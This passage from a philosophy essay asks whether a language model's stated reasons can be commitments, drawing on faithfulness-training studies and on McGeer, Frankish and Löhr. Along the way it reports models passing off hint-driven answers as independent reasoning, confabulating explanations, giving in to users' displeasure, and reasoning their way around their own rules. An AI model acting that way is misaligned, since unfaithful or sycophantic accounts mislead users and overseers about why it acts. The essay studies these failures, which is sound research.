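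Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap. Cheah and colleagues rewarded a model when it mentioned an added phrase that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. (Always or never mentioning the phrase would give a correlation of zero.) But a model that had learned to report neutral phrases was much worse at reporting a user's hints about the right answer, and usually the skill didn't transfer at all. These hints matter more in practice, because a model that follows a user's opinion may present its answer as independent reasoning.

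Training that aims only at explanations may also affect the answers. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a method that trains models to prefer explanations more consistent with their own decisions. Consistency improved more when the trained model explained its own decisions than when it explained those of the original, untrained model, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in how the model decided. The gains also depended on how the researchers estimated influence. On one set of questions, average consistency rose by 13% with one technique and 2.7% with another.

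### Whose description it is

On McGeer's account, when people's words and conduct don't match, those with first-person authority can judge for themselves which should change. In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues made that decision for the model by setting a number between 0 and 1. Training changed only behaviour at 1, only explanations at 0, and both at 0.5.

In the other studies, the model contributes even less. Hao and Ho wrote the definitions of "I", and Khursheed and colleagues wrote the rules and the reasons. Models wrote much of the training text, but under instructions, and the researchers usually kept only the text that fitted their purpose. The models are more like the schoolchildren whom adults described as tidy than like Josephine, who came up with her own reason for choosing the stockings. Even the children could have ignored the description, whereas developers can keep training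 a model until its outputs fit. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a self-description can shape what a model does, but they give very little evidence about whether a reason the model made up would do so.

A researcher could run a more direct test with the hotel assistant. She would give it lists of hotels that are equally near the station and equally quiet, like the row of identical stockings, so that the only pattern in its choices is a preference for the top of the list. She would collect a few thousand of its explanations that cite nearness to the station, then fine-tune one copy of the model on these and another on the same conversations with "quiet at night" as the reason instead. If the reason has come to influence the model's choices, the first copy should choose hotels near the station more often than the second in new conversations where the hotels really differ.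 A third copy could learn the explanations as the words of some other assistant, as models did with Sam's thoughts, to test whether it matters that the reason is the model's own.

Developers could also run a version of this experiment by accident if they fine-tune an assistant on its past conversations and check only whether its recommendations were good. The training text would then include the assistant's explanations, even any it had made up.

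## Whether a language model's stated reasons can be commitments

Suppose the hotel assistant that learned to say "near the station" went on to choose hotels near stations more often than the copy that learned to say "quiet at night". Its stated reason would have changed its conduct, but might still not be a commitment. A commitment sets a standard for later conduct, so that departing from it counts as a failure that someone should correct or explain. Someone who finds a stranger's shopping list in a second-hand coat may buy lentils because of it, but leaving them out would not be a failure of this kind.

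Philosophers who write about language models mostly argue about a broader question, whether models have mental states. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) define "inflationists" as people who think at least some ascriptions of mental states to models are warranted, and "deflationists" as people who think none are. But someone can think that models have beliefs and still deny that they make commitments. Frankish (2024) takes roughly this position in *What are large language models doing?*

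### What a commitment takes

On McGeer's account, people's self-descriptions can be commitments because people regulate their conduct by shared norms, repair mismatches between their words and their conduct, and live among others who hold them to account. Models meet part of the requirement about norms. They can state the norms McGeer lists, such as believing what the evidence supports, and can argue about how to apply them. But she also requires norms to regulate the speaker's own conduct, and a model's ability to explain a norm is weak evidence that the norm does so. Khursheed and colleagues gave models constitutions, and the models could cite their rules but still came to break them.

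Zawidzki doesn't give conditions for commitment, but one can infer from his theory that a committed speaker should both shape others towards shared norms and be shaped towards them. Models are clearly shaped in this way. They also shape others, for example when they correct a pupil's essay, and in Self-CTRL the juries that changed a model's behaviour were copies of that model. On a strict reading this isn't mindshaping, because Zawidzki reserves the word for mechanisms that evolution selected to make individuals alike. Perhaps a designer's purpose could take the place of natural selection.

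In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) suggests that if people shaped a social robot as they shape one another, it might learn to represent psychological states, keep its behaviour in line with changing norms, and read its own mind. It could then regulate itself by norms to a degree usually found only in humans, and meet the criteria for being a moral and legal person. Dorsch doesn't recommend trying this, because people would have to look after the robot's welfare when they already give humans, other animals and the environment less care than they owe them. His robot would keep adjusting as norms changed, whereas a chatbot's weights stay fixed until its developers retrain it.

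### Whose commitment, and for how long

A commitment requires someone who still exists when it falls due. In a footnote, Frankish asks what "model" refers to when we wonder whether a model has beliefs. He rejects the abstract type, such as GPT-4 in general, because abstract things don't cause anything by themselves. He assumes he is talking about a physical copy running on a server, but allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate, short-lived agent.

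Frankish doesn't apply this to commitments, but it matters a great deal for them. If each session is a separate agent, the reason the assistant gave for choosing the Aster can bind it only until the session ends, and a new session that picks a remote hotel breaks no commitment. If the agent is the copy on the server, it may be telling one user that it chooses hotels because they're near the station while telling another that it chooses them because they're quiet. A person who did that would owe both users an explanation, but the copy can't even detect the conflict unless someone saves a record of what it said.

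Some assistants save notes, much as people with poor memories keep diaries, and a promise still counts if its maker has to look it up. But the note is the model's only evidence of what it said, and a user or developer can edit it. The Swedish participants whose answers the researchers switched could at least sometimes remember their original answers.

Retraining causes a different difficulty. If developers fine-tune the assistant to prefer quiet hotels, it will drop its old reason without having found a fault in it. A person who changes her mind can usually say what changed it, or admit that she forgot. A firm's commitments, however, survive this kind of change. A hotel honours a booking even if the clerk who took it has left. So the most durable party to a model's commitments may be the service that a company runs under one name, whichever weights it uses. But then the company seems to have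 made the commitment, and the model only to have acted on its behalf.

### Noticing a lapse, or hearing about it

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a commitment, unlike a mere disposition, requires a certain response from someone who falls short of it. She must at least criticise herself or accept criticism from others, and be prepared to do better. On this view, a model that needs a user to point out its lapses could still have commitments.

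The requirement to do better is harder to meet. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines an advanced home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that gives its owner in Amsterdam the starting time of a film in Hong Kong. When the owner complains, it promises to be more careful about the time in future. If the system saves nothing from the conversation, this promise can't affect what it tells her next week. Within a single conversation, the promise could affect later answers, since the complaint stays in the context.

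A model that gives in to a critic may not be accepting the criticism. Wu's models usually switched to the other reply when a user preferred it, even though the user gave no reason. A researcher could test whether a model is accepting criticism or just giving in by having some users complain about lapses that happened and others about lapses that didn't. If the model apologises equally often to both groups, it is responding to the users' displeasure rather than to breaches of its own standard.

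It would be more impressive if a model noticed a lapse unprompted, but none of the researchers who ran the experiments on stated reasons tested this. Models that write out their reasoning before answering could check it against what they said earlier, but Khursheed's models often used their reasoning to explain why a rule didn't apply.

Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws a related distinction using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Chatbots adapt their behaviour to what users type, but Monti says that they don't reflect on norms and redirect their own conduct accordingly, as the theory requires of a communicative agent. This description fits the way Wu's models gave in to users, but it doesn't obviously fit a model that rejects an unjustified complaint and accepts a justified one.

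### Wanting to keep one's word

Frankish holds that what someone tells herself can govern her conduct if she believes she has made a commitment and wants to keep her commitments. His later chapter on language models implies that a model might believe it has made a commitment without wanting to keep its commitments.

To give models the benefit of the doubt, he adopts Dennett's test for having beliefs. A system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with that belief, and can't feasibly do so otherwise. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on the day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where her favourite author was married should go there. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted all this without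 crediting the model with a belief about the wedding. By the same test, the hotel assistant might believe that it had committed itself to recommending central hotels, if supposing so helped us to predict its recommendations. (He doesn't discuss such a case.)

Frankish is much less generous about desires. People inform, warn and promise because they are social creatures who need one another's help. A model has no needs, so he sees no basis for saying that it wants to inform or help anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by supposing only that it wants to play chess. He proposes that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", which consists of replying to text in ways people would find cooperative, that is, informative, truthful, relevant and clear. When it writes "I promise" or "I'm sorry", it is making a move in this game and isn't promising or apologising.

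People also make moves with sentences, but they use those sentences to guide what they do. If Frankish accepts that he should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain cracker contains it, he will not eat the cracker. The models he describes do nothing further with their conclusions. He concludes that they have the machinery of a supermind without the more basic mind that people use to operate it, and that "we have no way of getting them to self-regulate".

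Frankish's argument leaves more room for a motive than this suggests. A chess computer has no needs either, yet he grants it a desire to play chess because that helps us to predict what it will do. So designers could presumably give an assistant a tendency to keep to its stated reasons, as Velleman imagined a sensible designer doing with his robot. By Frankish's test, this tendency would count as a further desire only if it helped us to predict something that the desire to play the chat game did not. It would help whenever keeping to a stated reason was unwelcome. Suppose the user plainly hopes that the assistant will forget its remark about the station and praise the remote hotel he likes. If the assistant cared only about seeming cooperative in the chat game, we would expect it to oblige him.

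Frankish also explains why we shouldn't regard people as mere players of the chat game. Their talk is bound up with a great deal of other behaviour, and we need to attribute many more desires to them to make sense of all of it. That contrast was fair for ChatGPT 3.5, but it is weaker for an assistant that works out in text which hotel is nearest and then books a room there. Löhr notes that newer versions of ChatGPT already operate other applications. Frankish could answer that booking a room is only another move in a bigger game, and that the assistant still has no stake in the outcome.

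### Who answers for a broken promise

Löhr argues that when people assert or promise something, they normally become answerable to the particular person they are talking to. A man who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to her, and not to the whole town, that this is true. When a chatbot says such things, we look for someone who is answerable and may find nobody. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. (Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as stating, ordering and promising.)

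Several philosophers hold people, not computers, responsible for what computers say. Nickel (2013) says that ultimate responsibility lies with persons or companies, or with nobody, and thinks it absurd to hold a computer to its promises. Green and Michel (2022) treat text-generating systems as speaking on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Van Woudenberg and colleagues (2024) conclude that ChatGPT can't assert anything, because an asserter takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. Butlin and Viebahn consider the idea that losing credibility must be bad for an asserter. If so, they argue, the chatbots LaMDA and Sparrow are poor candidates, since nothing can be bad for a system without interests.

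Löhr accepts that a company is responsible for some of what its chatbot does. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes them an apology. But he then imagines an Alexa 2.0 that goes on learning in its owner's home. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes back to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and say that the device still has to learn. In Löhr's view, Amazon isn't responsible for this lapse because it could neither predict nor control it, and so no human is. He concludes that we must either admit that the chatbot never said or promised anything, which would leave us with no words for what it does, or stretch the notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself, which he prefers.

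The argument depends heavily on the device learning after its sale. The company has less of an excuse if the assistant's weights change only when the developer updates them. Unpredictability doesn't always excuse people anyway. A restaurant is responsible for a trainee waiter's mistakes even if nobody could have foreseen which ones he would make. And even if the company weren't responsible, it wouldn't follow that the chatbot was. The owner can stop trusting Alexa, but it is unclear what else holding it to account would involve.

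Who can answer for a confabulated reason may also depend on which of its two claims is in question. The company is better placed than the assistant to answer for the claim about the past, because its engineers can shuffle the list of hotels and find that a hotel's position on the list decided the choice. Only the system that makes the next recommendation can live up to the claim about how it chooses. The company could ensure that it does, but the company would then be honouring a commitment that it didn't know anyone had made on its behalf.

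### Imitation, function or outside control

One could conclude from this that models only imitate commitment. Their training text is full of people who promise, apologise and make excuses, so we should expect models to produce the same words whether or not they tend to act on them. *Conversations with Chatbots* argues that nothing in their design gives us good reason to think they have beliefs, intentions or knowledge yet. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes them as language automata, not agents. The essays about Putin give this view some support, since GPT-4o responded much the same way whoever had written them.

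But imitation alone can't disqualify models, since children learn to promise partly by copying adults, and Zawidzki counts imitation among the main ways people shape minds. Sceptics have to argue that nothing else ties a model's words to its later conduct. Goldstein and Levinstein answer several other sceptical arguments, including the objection that a system that receives only text can't understand the world. Their replies don't settle the matter here, because they focus more on whether models represent the world than on how models are disposed to act.

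Fleig-Goldstein makes the best case that a functional commitment is enough. He thinks researchers won't be able to identify a model's beliefs from its internal states in the foreseeable future, partly because methods that detect truthfulness on one task fail on others. He proposes a behavioural test instead. The researcher picks a goal and identifies the system's constraints, which are whatever limits its pursuit of that goal, such as hunger in a person or the text in a model's context. She then changes a constraint and checks whether the system adapts, so that it still does as well as its constraints allow. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability a meta-reflective capacity, and claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity with respect to that goal.

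The test also measures how strong a commitment is. One vegan might eat meat when a restaurant offers nothing else, another only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. On Fleig-Goldstein's definition, one system is more strongly committed than another if the constraints that defeat its commitment are a proper subset of those that defeat the other's. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither is more committed, because neither set of constraints contains the other.

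He also separates weak commitments from commitments that have exceptions. Two people might both eat meat on the island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking that survival justifies it. More willpower would change only the first person's behavior. Similarly, an assistant that ignores the station when a user is driving may have a sensible exception to its policy. A researcher could test the policy by deleting the walking times from the list, so that the assistant has to work them out from the addresses, and then adding a user who enthusiastically praises a remote hotel. If the assistant still recommends the nearest hotel to people who arrive by train, it has kept to its policy despite both changes.

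Even so, the test shows how robustly a system pursues a goal, but not whether it ever undertook to pursue it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with this capacity for winning at chess is committed to winning. For a stated reason to be a commitment, stating it has to affect what the system pursues. The researcher would therefore also need to show that the assistant would have pursued quiet just as robustly if it had said "quiet".

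A resourceful addict who finds his drug however hard others make it also seems to pass the test, even though he wishes he didn't want the drug. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the addict would stop looking if a treatment removed his craving, whereas a committed person would carry on without one. That reply seems good for addicts, but it is hard to say which of a model's tendencies count as cravings.

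The remaining possibility is that developers and users do the regulating. None of these philosophers says quite this, though Frankish comes close when he predicts that we will have to control the people who build and use models. This view also fits the training experiments, in which researchers decided whether a model's words or its conduct should change. Fleig-Goldstein cites Raphaël Millière's criticism that ordinary training produces only "shallow alignment". Such training reinforces habits, such as refusing certain requests, without enabling models to reason about conflicts between norms like honesty and harmlessness, and users can exploit those conflicts.

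McGeer would point out that other people regulate us too, but the chess beginner in her example gradually learns to regulate her own play and starts to correct her friends. A model may correct its users, but its developers decide which corrections will affect it in later conversations.

### How to tell them apart

These views predict different behavior from an assistant when nobody is checking. Imagine an assistant that books hotels for a user over several months and keeps a log that it reads before each booking. The log includes a reason the assistant made up for its first choice. A researcher changes this reason to nearness to the station in half of the logs and to quiet in the other half. She then secretly replaces one later booking with a hotel that doesn't fit the reason in its log.

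| Event | If it only imitates commitment | If it has a functional commitment | If others do the regulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions the odd booking | It says nothing | It points out the booking and offers to change it | It says nothing |
| The user complains | It apologises, but later bookings don't improve | It apologises, and later bookings fit the reason | It apologises, and later bookings fit the reason |
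| The researcher deletes the complaint from the log but leaves the reason | Bookings stay as they were | Bookings still fit the reason | Bookings stop fitting the reason |

The predictions are harder to tell apart if developers have trained the assistant to check its hotel bookings against its log, so the researcher should also use a reason that the developers could not have planned for. For example, the assistant might pick the first plumber on a list and explain the choice by saying that he works at weekends. If it later objects to a booking with a plumber who doesn't work at weekends, it is applying a standard that came from its own remark, even though its developers taught it to keep to such standards. McGeer would have little reason to object to that training, since parents teach children to keep their word without choosing what they promise.

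She could also attribute the reason in the log to a different assistant. If the bookings followed it just as closely, the assistant would be treating it as an instruction.

These results won't convince anyone who thinks a speaker must have something to lose to make a commitment. An assistant might notice and correct every lapse even if no lapse was bad for it. Whether anything can be bad for a model depends on its interests, which these tests of its bookings can't measure.
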